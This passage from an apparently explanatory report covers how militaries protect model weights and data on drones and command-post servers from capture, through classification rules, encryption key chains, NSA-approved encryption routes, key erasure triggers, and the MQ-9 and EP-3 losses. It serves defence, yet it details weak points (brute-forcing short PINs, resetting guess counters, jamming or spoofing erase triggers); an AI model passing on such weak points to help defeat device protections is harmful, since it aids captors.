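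The opposing argument is that a model may reveal no classified fact. Under the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), an official who classifies information must be able to describe the damage that its disclosure would do. The manual also tells officials not to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need. It would be hard to describe the damage from losing a detector that recognises a common tank, even if some of its training pictures were Secret. But if a detector recognises an enemy vehicle that nobody has publicly photographed, its list of target classes alone would show that the United States had seen the vehicle.

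Individual programmes may have settled the question for their own models. Each programme with classified elements has a security classification guide, which sets out the level of each kind of information. A guide could include a line for weights, but outsiders cannot find out how many do because the manual bars even unclassified guides from public release.

Labeling a model unclassified would not make it free to share. Its weights could still count as controlled unclassified information or as critical program information. According to DSCA's *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of the Pentagon's manual on arms sales, critical program information is technology whose loss would erode a US military advantage, and it can include software algorithms.

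Giving a model too low a classification could be hard to correct. A Canisius University blog post describes a hypothetical Secret language model whose answers contain Top Secret information. The model itself would then be Top Secret, and its owners would have to take it offline and clean the machines it ran on. This would be harder for a model already on forward devices, because every device would have to be recalled and captured ones would be out of reach.

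The simplest solution for an unclassified drone is to train its model only on unclassified or declassified pictures. Drones on unclassified networks produce plenty of these, but the model may then miss rare vehicles that appear only in Secret imagery. Developers who need the Secret pictures could train on them and then test whether the model reveals any of them. Passing the test would not rule out a leak, because methods the testers did not try might still extract the pictures.

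### The Army's unclassified tactical network

The Army has avoided part of the problem by keeping its lowest-level networks unclassified, an arrangement it calls "sensitive but unclassified-encrypted" (SBU-E). Radios and tablets carry sensitive but unclassified information, which commercial encryption protects in transit. Shephard Media's *AOC 2018* (2018) reported that the Army originally chose this arrangement because officials had concluded that the highest grade of encryption, which radios need to carry Secret information, reduced the range of the smallest units' radios, increased their power use and made them more complex.

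*Army Eyes 'All-Secret' Network for Battalion Comms* (Rivers, 2020) reported that the Army planned to move battalion communications to a secure but unclassified network. Major General Anthony Potts, who then ran the Army's tactical network programmes, gave a further reason in SoldierMod's *Network design for the Army of 2030 and beyond*, saying that encrypted unclassified links let US units work with allies "without the complexity of setting up a Secret environment". By then, the Army had fielded the network to its brigades that advise foreign forces and to several infantry formations. ExecutiveGov quoted a signal officer in the 82nd Airborne Division who called the unclassified network the "biggest game-changer" among his unit's new tools because it let low-level users run software in the field.

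The best argument for SBU-E is speed. The position of an enemy mortar may matter for ten minutes, and a Secret network that takes twenty minutes to deliver it keeps the information secure but delivers it too late to protect soldiers. In the 101st Airborne's exercise, the unclassified network kept fire-support teams and gun crews in digital contact throughout. Blazek and Cundiff belonged to the brigade that ran the test, but they reported its failures in detail, which makes their favourable conclusion more credible. An enemy who captures an SBU-E tablet gets whatever it holds, which will include no Secret documents if users have followed the rules.

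The data that classification rules allow on a device can still cause harm if captured. Friendly positions on an unclassified tablet are as useful to an enemy gunner as the same positions on a Secret one. SBU-E limits the sensitivity of what a unit carries, so it works only if commanders don't load extra material for convenience.

The U.S. Army's rules for small drones leave much of that judgement to commanders. *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026) covers drones of 55 pounds or less, except those that collect intelligence. A drone needs no formal security authorisation if it, its controller and its viewing screens stay off the department's network (a "closed loop"). In the memo, the Army accepts that buying networked drones quickly and in large numbers will bring more cybersecurity risk.

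The closed loop protects the department's network from the drone but does little to protect the drone's contents from a captor, who needs no network to reach them. The memo requires colonels and officers of equal rank to ensure that data a drone uses, stores or transmits "is protected", but it doesn't specify how, so a careful colonel may ban anything sensitive from the memory card while another may consider a password enough.

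### When unclassified pieces add up

The strongest objection to keeping forward data unclassified is that many harmless facts can together reveal a secret. A fuel delivery, a field hospital's location and a road closure may each be unclassified, but a map showing all three may indicate where a brigade is about to attack. Officials call this the aggregation problem, and US rules address it as "classification by compilation". The Department of Defense manual applies the term when a combination of unclassified items discloses something classified that no single item does. A combination of Secret items can become Top Secret in the same way.

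The manual also warns officials not to classify a collection just because it is large. The combination has to reveal something new, and the official has to be able to describe the damage disclosure would cause. This limit is sensible, since otherwise any full hard drive might count as Secret. But under the manual, a senior official is expected to identify such combinations in advance and write them into a classification guide. On an SBU-E server, the combination builds up as messages arrive, and no official is there to judge when it becomes sensitive.

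Cross-domain filters are poorly suited to catching files that are harmless individually but sensitive together, because a filter that inspects one file at a time will release a hundred of them as readily as one. Language models make the problem worse because they can summarize everything a server holds about one valley in seconds, whether the request comes from a staff officer or from an enemy who has captured the running server.

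The danger therefore depends mainly on how much one device holds. A captured drone with one route and one map square would reveal little, and a squad's tablet perhaps a day of local positions. A brigade server may hold months of reports from every unit, and it would be a mistake to treat it as unclassified just because each report is. The Army could reduce the risk by loading each device with data for only the area and time period its user needs, and by deleting older reports automatically. It could also protect brigade servers as if they were Secret while leaving squad tablets on the unclassified network. An enemy could still capture several tablets and combine their contents, so units also need to consider what their neighbours' devices hold.

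## Encrypted storage and where the key is kept

Even when a unit limits what it loads, a useful device still carries something an enemy would want. Encrypted storage is the usual protection, but both the Russian Jetson modules and the American biometric scanners reportedly lacked it. A captor will rarely try to break modern encryption, because it is easier to look for the key, which some developers leave on the same drive as the files. An officer at a server can memorize part of the key or carry it in a pocket, but a drone has no one aboard to do this.

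### The chain of keys

Most storage encryption uses two keys. The software generates a random data key, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the weights, maps and documents with it. It then encrypts the data key with a key-encryption key, whose only job is to lock the other one, and stores the locked data key beside the files. The software does not store the key-encryption key at all. It recomputes that key at every start-up from one or more secrets:

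```
encrypted files    = Encrypt(data key, files)
locked data key    = Encrypt(key-encryption key, data key)
key-encryption key = Derive(hardware secret, passphrase or token secret)
```

The hardware secret is a random number that the manufacturer or the owner burns into the processor or a separate security chip. Software can make the chip calculate with this number but cannot read it if the chip works as intended. A person supplies the other secret by remembering a passphrase or carrying a token such as a smart card. Designers can use either secret alone or both. "Derive" stands for a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse.

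On a command-post server, an officer types the passphrase, the chip combines it with the hardware secret, and the result unlocks the data key. A check value beside the locked key reveals a wrong passphrase immediately. Once unlocked, the data key stays in working memory, and the software uses it to decrypt each part of the drive as a program reads it.

Because a separate data key encrypts the drive, the software can change a passphrase by re-encrypting only that 32-byte key. Several officers can each have their own passphrase, because the software can store a copy of the data key locked with each one. The separate key also allows quick erasure, since destroying every copy of it makes all the files unreadable.

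The secrets that the key depends on determine what an enemy has to capture. If the key depends on a passphrase alone, a copy of the drive is enough, and the captor can test guesses on as many computers as they own. If it depends on the hardware secret alone, the copied drive is useless without the chip, but anyone who holds the whole device can start it. If it depends on both, the captor has to guess the passphrase on the captured device.

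### Guessing a PIN

A random 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. A laboratory that tested a trillion of them every second would need more than 10^57 years to try them all. A large quantum computer could shorten the search but would still need about 2^128 steps, so the key should protect even data that stays classified for 25 years.

The PIN that leads to that key is far easier to guess. Six digits allow only a million combinations. Suppose a captor has copied a drive whose key depends on a six-digit PIN and nothing else. Designers make the derivation step deliberately slow, so assume each guess takes a tenth of a second on one computer:

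```
1,000,000 guesses × 0.1 seconds = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours
```

Ten computers could try every six-digit PIN in under three hours, and on average they would find the right one in half that time. Trying every eight-digit PIN would take one computer 116 days, but a hundred computers would need little more than a day. A passphrase of six words picked at random from a list of 7,776 would take a million computers hundreds of millions of years to guess. Short PINs persist partly because few soldiers will want to type six words in the dark with gloves on.

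Including the hardware secret in the key derivation prevents the captor from spreading guesses over other computers and lets the chip count his failed attempts. If the chip locks permanently after ten wrong attempts, his chance of opening the drive is 10 in 1,000,000. If it enforces an hour's wait between attempts, a million guesses take 114 years.

Both figures assume a random PIN. People choose birthdays, repeated digits and unit numbers, so an informed captor's first ten guesses are much more likely to succeed than ten random ones. The limit on guesses also depends on how well the chip protects its counter. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware-security researcher at the University of Cambridge, bypassed the limit on an iPhone 5c by copying the phone's storage chip and restoring the copy after every few wrong guesses. More recent security chips keep the count inside the chip, so restoring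 the storage does not reset it.

A permanent lock can also keep out the device's owner. A tired officer who mistypes the PIN ten times could lock a brigade out of its own orders, so units need a recovery key or a second copy of the data farther from the front, and someone has to guard that too.

### Devices that must start alone

If a brief power dip restarts a drone's computer in flight, the model has to be running again within seconds, and nobody is there to enter a PIN. Whatever unlocks the model must already be on board or arrive by radio.

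The simplest design derives the key-encryption key from the hardware secret alone. This stops a captor from reading a storage chip pulled from a burnt wreck, which is probably a common situation. It protects an intact drone much less, because the drone decrypts its model when anyone connects a battery. Secure boot, which stops altered software from starting, makes it harder for the captor to then extract the weights, but by then the weights are in memory.

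A safer method is to load the key before launch and hold it only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. The crew transfers the data key from a key loader connected to the drone, and nothing on the drive can reproduce it. When the drone crashes and its battery fails, the key is lost and only encrypted files remain. The drawback is that a restart in flight also erases the key. The drone can then fall back on simpler software, such as a program that holds a compass course, but it will not recognise targets. Designers could add a small backup battery to preserve the key through short power dips, but that battery would also preserve it after a crash.

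The launch crew then becomes a target, because its loader holds the keys for every drone the crew is about to fly. Giving each drone a new key for each flight limits the damage if a loader or drone is captured.

A US project has applied much of this to radio links. *A compact end cryptographic unit for tactical unmanned systems* (2019) describes a credit-card-sized encryption module that the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were developing for unmanned vehicles that might not return. Its key-management system generates mission keys on board and destroys them when the mission ends or the device is compromised, which spares units much of the work of guarding and loading classified keys. The module protects data in transit classified up to Secret, but NSA had not certified it when the paper appeared. Protecting a stored model is harder because a drive's data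 can only be decrypted with the key that encrypted it, while a radio can agree a new key each time it reconnects.

Another option splits the key between the drone and its ground station:

```
data key = drone's share XOR ground station's share
```

XOR compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they differ. Each share is a random 256-bit number, and a captor who holds only one share learns nothing about the data key and still has to search all 10^77 possibilities. When the drone restarts, it requests the missing share from the ground station over an encrypted link, so jamming the link prevents a restart. The method also fails if the station sends its share to a captured drone, which can happen when the operator has not noticed the capture.

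Releasing the whole key over the network works in a similar way but moves the decision to a central server. The device identifies itself at start-up, and the server checks it against a list and sends the key. Data centres already start some of their machines this way. A headquarters can log each request and refuse a device reported missing, which suits a brigade with many vehicles better than separate key shares at many ground stations. But the device stores the credential that identifies it, and a captor can use that credential until someone removes the device from the list. The protection therefore depends on how quickly people report losses. The Dive-LD that Iran captured in September had drifted for more than a day beforehand, which would have left plenty of time to block it if its owners knew it was adrift.

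When a key is sent by radio, an enemy can record the encrypted exchange and keep it until a quantum computer can break the public-key methods that protect many such links. NSA's *Capability Packages* shows NSA preparing for this. In March 2026 the agency updated its designs for commercial encryption of data in transit and added quantum-resistant algorithms as objectives, not firm requirements.

The last option is to store no model on the drone's drive. Instead, a vehicle or launcher sends the weights into the drone's memory at start-up. Whether this is practical depends on the size of the model. A small detector with seven million eight-bit weights takes up 7 megabytes and crosses a one-megabit-per-second radio link in about a minute. EdgeRunner 20B, at 10 gigabytes, would take about 22 hours on the same link, or 13 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Developers also have to stop the operating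 system from copying memory to the drive, which many systems do when memory runs short or a program crashes.

None of these methods suits every platform. For a one-way drone on a flight of under an hour, loading the key at launch is probably best, because a drone that restarts halfway to its target may be lost anyway. A ground vehicle that stays close to its own headquarters can fetch a key over the network. An underwater vehicle on a survey lasting days has no crew and no usable radio link while submerged, so its designers have little choice but to keep the unlocking secret on board and rely on tamper-resistant hardware to protect it.

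### Type 1 equipment and high value products

A unit that wants to store classified data on such a device must encrypt it by a route that NSA approves. The traditional route is a Type 1 product, which NSA certifies to protect classified information. Much Type 1 equipment is a Controlled Cryptographic Item (CCI), which is unclassified without its key but which the government tracks through a special accounting system for communications-security equipment. Some of this equipment contains classified algorithms, so an enemy who captures it may learn something about the design even without recovering the key.

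NSA created the Cryptographic High Value Product (CHVP) category to relax those controls. The rules are in Instruction 4031 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security policy for the US government's classified and military systems. CNSS's *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012), which established the category, limits a CHVP to unclassified components and algorithms, and to information no higher than Secret. Top Secret data normally needs classified or CCI equipment. General Dynamics Mission Systems, which makes these encryptors, dates the current instruction to 9 September 2019 on its page *Cryptographic High Value Product (CHVP) Encryption*, so some details of the 2012 rules may have changed. The company counts CHVPs as a kind of Type 1 product, and on that usage the practical difference is between CCI and non-CCI equipment.

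Under the 2012 rules, handling depends on whether the product is keyed. CNSS lets a unit treat an unkeyed CHVP much like a computer or a military radio. A keyed CHVP needs the same protection as its key, which can be as high as Secret. Some products are activated by a removable physical token, called an ignition key, or by a PIN. Removing the token or locking the PIN makes the product unkeyed, even though the secret key is still inside in a form that nobody can activate.

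This rule suits a radio in a truck, whose driver can pull out the token and walk away with it. On a drone, the token has to fly with the encryptor, so the drone stays keyed for its whole flight and an enemy who captures it gets both parts.

The government's reporting rules are stricter for the loss of a keyed CHVP than an unkeyed one. The organisation's own security authority handles the loss of an unkeyed CHVP, but the loss of a keyed one must be reported to NSA, the key-management authority, the responsible security authority and the department's office for monitoring such incidents. A force that lost keyed encryptors as fast as Russia launched Molniya drones in September 2025 would have to report more than 70 incidents a day.

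Keys that are erased when the power fails should reduce that burden, but only if the erasure can be verified. CNSS requires units to treat a broken CHVP as keyed unless someone has confirmed that its key was erased, and nobody can inspect a drone behind enemy lines. Department of Defense policy also adds accounting work by calling for an inventory of communications-security equipment that includes both CHVPs and CCI.

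Keys must come from NSA or a source it approves, and anyone who loads an unencrypted key needs a clearance at that key's level and a need to know. A platoon that flies Secret drones therefore needs cleared people at the launch site.

CHVPs still fit unmanned systems better than CCI equipment does, and their makers sell them on that basis. General Dynamics Mission Systems markets its TACLANE-C175N for unmanned operations and lists a function that destroys keys, "Render Useless Zeroize", among its features. The TACLANE-C175N encrypts network traffic, so a drone that carries one still needs something else to protect the model on its drive. The company says NSA has also certified CHVPs for data at rest, and refers buyers to a 2018 CNSS policy on unmanned systems for the rules on encryption, tamper protection and erasure.

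### Two layers of commercial encryption

The other route is Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), in which customers build an NSA-approved design from commercial products. NSA publishes each design as a "capability package" that names no brands. The package for stored data is the Data-at-Rest Capability Package 5.1.0, dated March 2026. Customers choose products from an approved list, configure them as the package directs and register the result with NSA.

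The package requires two layers because no single commercial product has passed the kind of examination that Type 1 equipment undergoes. According to NSA's *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency's confidence rests on laboratory evaluation of each component, its own risk assessments, and testing of the designs. That is a serious review, but commercial products still have flaws. In 2018 Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University in the Netherlands reported that several popular solid-state drives with built-in encryption did not tie the data key to the user's password. Anyone who could alter the drive's internal software could skip the password check and read all the data.

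A second layer covers that kind of mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy has a one-in-twenty chance of having a working attack on each product. If the flaws are independent, the chance of defeating both is one in 400. Shared weaknesses reduce the benefit. If both products use the same cryptographic library, or a user chooses the same passphrase for both, one successful attack can open both layers.

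Version 5.1.0 adds a design in which both layers are full-disk encryption software. This could suit small computers, since it needs no special drive. But both programs run on the same processor, so an attacker who controls that processor while the disk is unlocked has defeated both.

The new version also expands the situations in which users should present more than one kind of proof, such as a token and a passphrase. This helps when a laptop is lost, because whoever finds it is less likely to have both. An unattended drone, however, may carry every secret needed to start it. Two layers would then protect against a flaw in either product but do little against a captor who switches the drone on.

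NSA has expanded an optional feature that restricts access based on the device's location. A server could, for example, refuse to unlock outside its own base. This restriction works less well at the front, where devices are supposed to operate near or beyond enemy lines and where jamming and false signals make satellite positions unreliable. If a device relied on GPS to decide whether to unlock, a captor could unlock it by faking signals for the expected location.

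A lost device can also be recovered, as when Iran gave back the two Saildrones it seized in 2022. An enemy who holds a device for even one night can install software that records a passphrase. If someone then unlocks the device as usual, the enemy may receive the secret that the encryption had protected during its capture. It is safer to treat a recovered device as compromised and examine it without entering any credentials, even if the seals look intact.

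Shift5 (2026), a US company that makes software for defence and transport systems, announced in June 2026 that its data-at-rest software had joined the CSfC list, seven months after the software was certified under the government's evaluation scheme for commercial security products. This is one indication of how long approval takes. It is much longer than the few weeks between software updates on some drones, but much shorter than the two to five years needed for a new cross-domain solution. A listing covers one component, so a customer still needs another component for the other layer.

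### Comparing the routes

| | CCI Type 1 equipment | CHVP | CSfC data at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest classification | Top Secret, if NSA certifies the product for it | Secret | Top Secret, if the responsible official accepts the design |
| Handling | Tracked through the special accounting system, even without a key | Like a computer or radio without a key; at the key's level with one | Depends on the package |
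| Cost | Competitive purchase price and low lifetime cost, according to a maker | The same | Cheap products, but extra equipment and upkeep, according to the same maker |
| Fit for attritable drones | Poor, because each loss exposes controlled equipment | Reasonable for Secret data if the crew loads keys at launch | Good for attended servers; start-up is the problem on drones |

The cost entries come from a comparison by General Dynamics Mission Systems, which sells CCI and CHVP equipment and so has an interest in making the commercial route look expensive. The comparison gives no prices. Its point about extra equipment is most convincing for network encryption, where each layer may need its own box. Two software layers on one drive add licences and administration but not weight, which matters on a small drone.

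Many attritable drones should need none of the three, because they carry no classified data. One layer of ordinary commercial encryption, with a separate key for each drone, could protect an unclassified detector and a map. It would cost the maker very little, and it would have kept Ukrainian investigators from reading the files on a dead Russian module. The US Army's 2026 guidance for small drones lets individual colonels choose the method. Requiring at least this much encryption would be an easy improvement.

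### A device seized while running

Storage encryption stops protecting data once someone has unlocked the drive. Anyone who captures a server with an open session can copy its documents to a portable drive without the key, because the encryption software decrypts each one as it did for the staff. A second layer of encryption does not help in this case, since both layers are already unlocked.

Sleep mode can create the same problem. A closed laptop may look switched off while its memory still has power and holds the key. Units that move with encrypted laptops should shut them down fully, although that means waiting for a restart at each stop.

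Staff can limit what a captor can read by dividing a server's storage into volumes encrypted with separate keys and opening only the one for the current operation. A captor would then get this week's orders, but last month's reports would stay encrypted. Language models that retrieve documents complicate this, because the software builds a searchable index with copies of passages from every file. If one index covers the whole archive and sits in the open volume, locking the original documents does little to protect their contents.

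Requiring the token to stay in the server also gives partial protection. An officer can lock the drive in a second by pulling the token out while leaving, if the software then wipes the data key from memory. Some products only lock the screen and leave the key in memory.

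## Erasing keys and data on loss

Zeroization is the deliberate erasure of keys, and sometimes data, so that nobody can recover them. One example is wiping a server's key from memory when an officer pulls out the token. A modern device can erase a key almost instantly, so most of the difficulty is in the trigger, the event that starts the erasure. If the trigger fires too late, the enemy gets the key, and if it fires by mistake, a working drone loses its model in flight.

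### Why devices erase the key and leave the data

A data key is 32 bytes long, and a chip can overwrite it in well under a thousandth of a second. Overwriting the files takes as long as filling the drive. For a terabyte on cheap storage that writes 100 megabytes a second:

```
1,000,000 MB ÷ 100 MB per second = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours
```

Overwriting a fast solid-state drive might take about 15 minutes, which is still too long for a falling drone. American aircrews had this problem in 2001. The U.S. Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment*, a report on a spy plane that landed in China that year, records that the disks on another type of plane, the Air Force's RC-135, took about three hours to overwrite, when the goal was less than 30 minutes.

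Overwriting is also unreliable on flash storage. To spread wear, a flash drive writes new data to fresh blocks and leaves the old version in place until it needs the space. An encrypted data key stored on the drive may therefore survive an overwrite, and on a drone that starts without a PIN, the processor could still decrypt the old copy. Designers can avoid this by keeping the key in volatile memory or in a security chip that erases it in place. They can also let the device destroy the hardware secret the key depends on. If that secret is stored in fuses, software cannot reset the burnt ones, but it can burn the rest so that every bit reads the same. The device can then never decrypt its old files, even for its owner.

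US government guidance calls this approach cryptographic erase. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current edition of a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide, defines sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". This definition suits captured devices because the owner has to decide whether to plan for a technician working for an afternoon or a state laboratory working for a year. The new edition expands the advice on cryptographic erase and clarifies when owners may rely on it even though someone else manages the keys (NIST, 2025). For most other methods, the guide refers readers to IEEE 2883, an engineering standard, or to NSA's specifications.

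Cryptographic erase works only if the device encrypted the data from the start and no usable copy of the key remains within the enemy's reach. A spare key at headquarters does no harm when a drone crashes forty kilometres away, but one kept at the launch site does if the enemy captures that site too.

The company blog post *Tidying Up* summarises the rules for erasing keys and other secrets in FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules. A module must overwrite its secrets with zeros, ones or random data and treat them as inaccessible afterwards. It must also erase any checksum of a secret, since a captor could use the checksum to test guesses. It must then indicate that the erasure is complete. If a drone is captured, its own side cannot see that indication, so a designer might have the drone transmit it as a last message. This could help a unit that would otherwise have to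 report losing an encryptor with its key loaded.

### The triggers and how each fails

The simplest trigger for erasure is a button the operator presses. It fails if the operator is dead, has fled, or waits too long in the hope of saving the device. Makers may add a cover or a second step to prevent accidental presses, but using the button then takes a few more seconds and a steadier hand.

A remote erase command lets someone in a safer place decide when to wipe the device, but it needs a working link. The jamming that brings a drone down will usually block the command as well, and a captor can disconnect the antenna. The sender also has to know that the device is in trouble. The command needs strong authentication, because an enemy who can forge it could wipe a whole fleet.

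A tamper sensor detects an opened case or an abnormal temperature or voltage. It needs its own power for as long as the device holds a secret, including months in a warehouse. It does not detect a captor who leaves the case shut and plugs a cable into a port. Vibration or a mechanic opening the wrong panel can set it off by mistake.

With a heartbeat, the device receives signed messages at regular intervals and erases its key if none arrives for a set time. Because losing the link triggers the erasure, this works where a remote command cannot get through, but jamming can also make healthy drones erase their keys. If a ground station sends the messages automatically, a captured drone will keep its key as long as the link still reaches it. The device also needs a clock that the captor cannot stop. If cutting the power stops the timer, it must also erase the key.

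Some devices could erase themselves on leaving a set area. This suits a server that should never leave a brigade's ground, but not an attack drone, whose targets lie outside any area its owner controls. Faked satellite signals, which can defeat a location-based lock, could also make a device erase itself when it has not left its area. If the enemy overruns the area, this trigger would not erase a server that is still inside it.

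A crash sensor detects a sudden shock. Even a violent impact normally leaves time to erase a 32-byte key, provided the sensor and its wiring survive the first milliseconds. The greater weakness is that many losses involve no impact. The Dive-LD drifted until Iran took it, and a drone caught in a net or gliding down after its motor fails may land gently. If designers lower the threshold to catch soft landings, the crew's own rough landings will trigger the sensor.

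All of these triggers need electricity. If the battery breaks off in a crash or runs flat before a trigger fires, a key in permanent storage stays there, where the enemy can look for it. Keeping the key only in volatile memory avoids this, but leaves the device exposed until the battery runs out, which may be hours after a soft landing. A key that has to survive restarts needs a different rule, such as erasing it while the battery still has some charge, though this will also erase the key on a drone left too long in storage.

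### Choosing the time limit

The heartbeat is the trigger best suited to a drone with no one aboard, and its usefulness depends on the time limit. Suppose, for illustration, that link dropouts last two minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which long dropouts become steadily rarer. Then:

```
chance that one dropout exceeds the limit  = e^(−limit ÷ 2 minutes)
chance of a false wipe over 20 dropouts    = 1 − (1 − chance for one)^20
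```

| Limit | One dropout exceeds it | At least one false wipe in 20 dropouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8.2% | 82% |
| 10 minutes | 0.67% | 13% |
| 15 minutes | 0.055% | 1.1% |
| 20 minutes | 0.0045% | 0.09% |

With a 10-minute limit, a unit flying a hundred such drones through twenty dropouts each would expect to wipe about 13 of them by mistake. A 20-minute limit nearly eliminates these mistakes but doubles the time between the last signal and the erasure. The enemy's time with a live device can more than double. If soldiers reach the wreck eight minutes after the last signal, they have two minutes with the device under the shorter limit and twelve under the longer one.

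At 100 megabytes a second, a prepared captor could copy a model the size of EdgeRunner 20B from an unlocked server in under two minutes. Most soldiers who find a drone will not have the cable, software or plan to do this, so a heartbeat protects mainly against the laboratory that receives the device later.

The exponential assumption underestimates long dropouts. Hills, buildings and antenna angles cause ordinary dropouts, but a jammer can cut a drone's link for as long as the drone stays within range. If just one of the twenty dropouts is a jamming episode averaging 30 minutes, it has a 72% chance of exceeding a 10-minute limit and a 51% chance of exceeding a 20-minute one. Extending the limit therefore hardly helps, and the enemy can wipe drones by jamming them.

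A second condition would handle this better. A drone that has lost its link but is still flying at 300 metres has not been captured, so the timer could start only when height and airspeed both fall to zero. The designer could then set a limit of a minute or two. The drone would have to measure its height and speed correctly, and a damaged sensor that still reported flight would prevent erasure. A longer backup limit that applies whatever the sensors show would cover that case.

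The right limit also depends on how much disruption a false wipe causes. A ground vehicle that can fetch its key again over the network is interrupted only briefly, but a drone halfway to its target with no spare key cannot complete its mission.

### The MQ-9 in the Black Sea

The best-known reported remote wipe was of an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance and strike drone. The US said a Russian Su-27 fighter clipped the drone's propeller over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023, and the operators then brought it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. According to European Security & Defence's *Tensions Raised in Black Sea Region After Downing of US MQ-9* (2023), two US officials told CNN that the operators had remotely wiped the drone's sensitive software during the descent.

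Officials speaking on the record were less specific. CBS News' *Moscow will try to retrieve U.S. drone wreckage in Black Sea* quotes General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who mentioned "mitigating measures" and was "quite confident that whatever was of value is no longer of value". He did not describe a wipe, and Scientific American suggested only that his words might imply some ability to disable the drone's technology remotely. The claim of a wipe therefore rests on unnamed officials, whose government had reason to discourage Russia from searching.

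The erasure is still plausible, because the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The operators could see the aircraft was lost, still had a link to it, and had time to act while it descended. Milley estimated that some of the debris had sunk to at least 4,000 feet. The Russians reached the site, but Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CNN* (2023) reports that the US believed they had recovered only pieces of fibreglass and other small fragments. Operators would have none of these advantages if enemy jamming brought a drone down on enemy ground.

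### The EP-3 on Hainan

Having a crew on board does not guarantee that keys and data are erased. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E, a propeller aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals, about 70 nautical miles from Hainan Island. The EP-3E rolled almost upside down and fell about 14,000 feet before the pilot regained full control. He landed at a Chinese airfield 29 minutes after the collision, and the 24 crew members left the aircraft about 26 minutes later. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) made the damage assessment public.

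The encryption keys were mostly protected. The crew zeroized the 16 encryption devices left on board, and the investigators judged that erasure completely effective. The crew also threw out about 95% of the paper keys and codebooks. They tore up the rest by hand, which was a poor method, since US experts showed that they could piece together key tape torn the same way. But NSA replaced every key within 15 hours except the worldwide GPS key, which had some 250,000 users and took 11 days to replace.

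The crew had much less success destroying the computers. The plane had no shredder, and their main tool was a dull fire axe about 16 inches long. One officer used it on three laptops and probably destroyed the drive in only one, although the crew threw two of the three out of a hatch. Someone threw another computer to the floor. The crew put a laptop full of signals-analysis software in the galley undamaged because they expected to come down in the sea. China later returned that laptop with its drives shattered, and U.S. Navy and NSA investigators concluded that the Chinese had copied the drives before breaking them.

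The investigators tested the crew's methods by dropping, stamping on and striking similar machines, but they could never rule out recovering the data. Encrypting the drives and erasing their keys would have protected the data better in a second than the crew did with the axe, and the team recommended moving toward this approach. It rated the harm to US encryption as low and the harm to tactical eavesdropping on China as medium.

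The report blames a lack of training more than a lack of time. It concludes that the crew could have thrown everything sensitive overboard, but only one of the 24 had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill, and eight had no destruction training at all. Shock alone does not explain why destruction went worse than the bail-out preparations, which the same crew had often practised and carried out largely without trouble. CBS News reported that a separate Navy investigation found no fault with the crew's performance but recommended regular destruction drills. The two findings are compatible if the fault lay with the commands that sent an unpractised crew, and the damage assessment also criticises those commands.

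### A command post about to be overrun

Erasing data is easier in some ways at a command post than on a damaged aircraft, because the staff are on the ground and usually have some warning. But a command post also has more machines and paper to deal with, and more people, each of whom may assume that someone else has erased the server.

The EP-3 crew's mistakes suggest an order for erasing keys and data. The crew disabled their secure communications early and had no secure contact until after landing, when an officer remembered the frequency of a satellite radio whose encryption device nobody had yet zeroized. They used it to report, then erased its key. A command post should keep one radio and its key until last. As soon as an attack looks likely, the staff can erase spare keys, old reports, backup drives and question logs, since they can fight without them. They should next erase the server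 with the current orders and the language model, when they no longer need it or can no longer defend it.

To erase a server, staff have to delete the key from its drive and shut the machine down, which may mean disconnecting a backup battery. They also have to collect tokens, written passphrases and any laptop that holds copies, and shred or burn any paper.

Other units that the EP-3 investigators visited in 2001 already used staged destruction. RC-135 crews destroyed non-essential material first, then overwrote the disks and zeroized the encryption devices. Marine radio teams zeroized non-essential equipment when contact with the enemy was probable, and kept thermite grenades, which burn hot enough to melt metal, for an imminent attack. Army Special Forces teams carried as little as possible. These practices are 25 years old, but staged destruction suits a modern server at least as well,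 because little is lost in the early stages if the attack never comes.

More than one person should have the authority to give the order. On the RC-135, any of three people could give it: the pilot, the lead electronic warfare officer or the airborne mission supervisor. A command post could let each operator erase their own tablet and give the shift officer and a deputy authority over the server. Written conditions, such as enemy troops within a certain distance or the loss of the last defended road, would also help, so that a captain does not have to make up a rule under fire. Wider authority brings more false alarms. Keeping an exact copy of the server's contents further back, as the investigators recommended for aircraft, makes those alarms less damaging and the order easier to give.

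Someone also has to check that the destruction is complete. The EP-3's mission commander left the aircraft believing that the crew had destroyed or thrown out everything classified. The officer who should have overseen the work had been swinging the axe and throwing material out of the hatch, so he didn't know what was happening elsewhere in the cabin. In a command post, the person in charge should stay free to check off each item on a list. A headquarters further back needs the same list to know which keys and accounts to cancel. The EP-3's own inventory was so incomplete that investigators learned of some classified items only when they got the aircraft back.

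Drills should include conditions that could disrupt the plan, such as darkness, noise, casualties and a missing officer. The EP-3 squadron's instructions put the crew's safety ahead of destruction. Likewise, a commander should not delay evacuation to destroy files while the exit is closing.

### Destroying the hardware

Erasing a key leaves the chips and circuit boards intact, so an enemy can still study how they work. Physical self-destruction is meant to prevent this. In 2013 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, launched a programme called Vanishing Programmable Resources to develop electronics that work normally until a signal makes them break down. In 2015 researchers from PARC, a Xerox company, demonstrated a chip that shattered into small fragments on command. The demonstration involved a single chip, but a drone contains many chips from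 ordinary suppliers. It is not publicly known whether any fielded military device uses the technology.

Explosive or heat-producing charges are older and more certain to ruin a circuit board, but they endanger the people around them. Crews have to store, transport and repair equipment that can burn or explode, and a soldier who recovers a crashed drone cannot know whether its charge has fired. Charges can also fail, as the warheads did on several Russian drones that Ukrainian investigators took apart.

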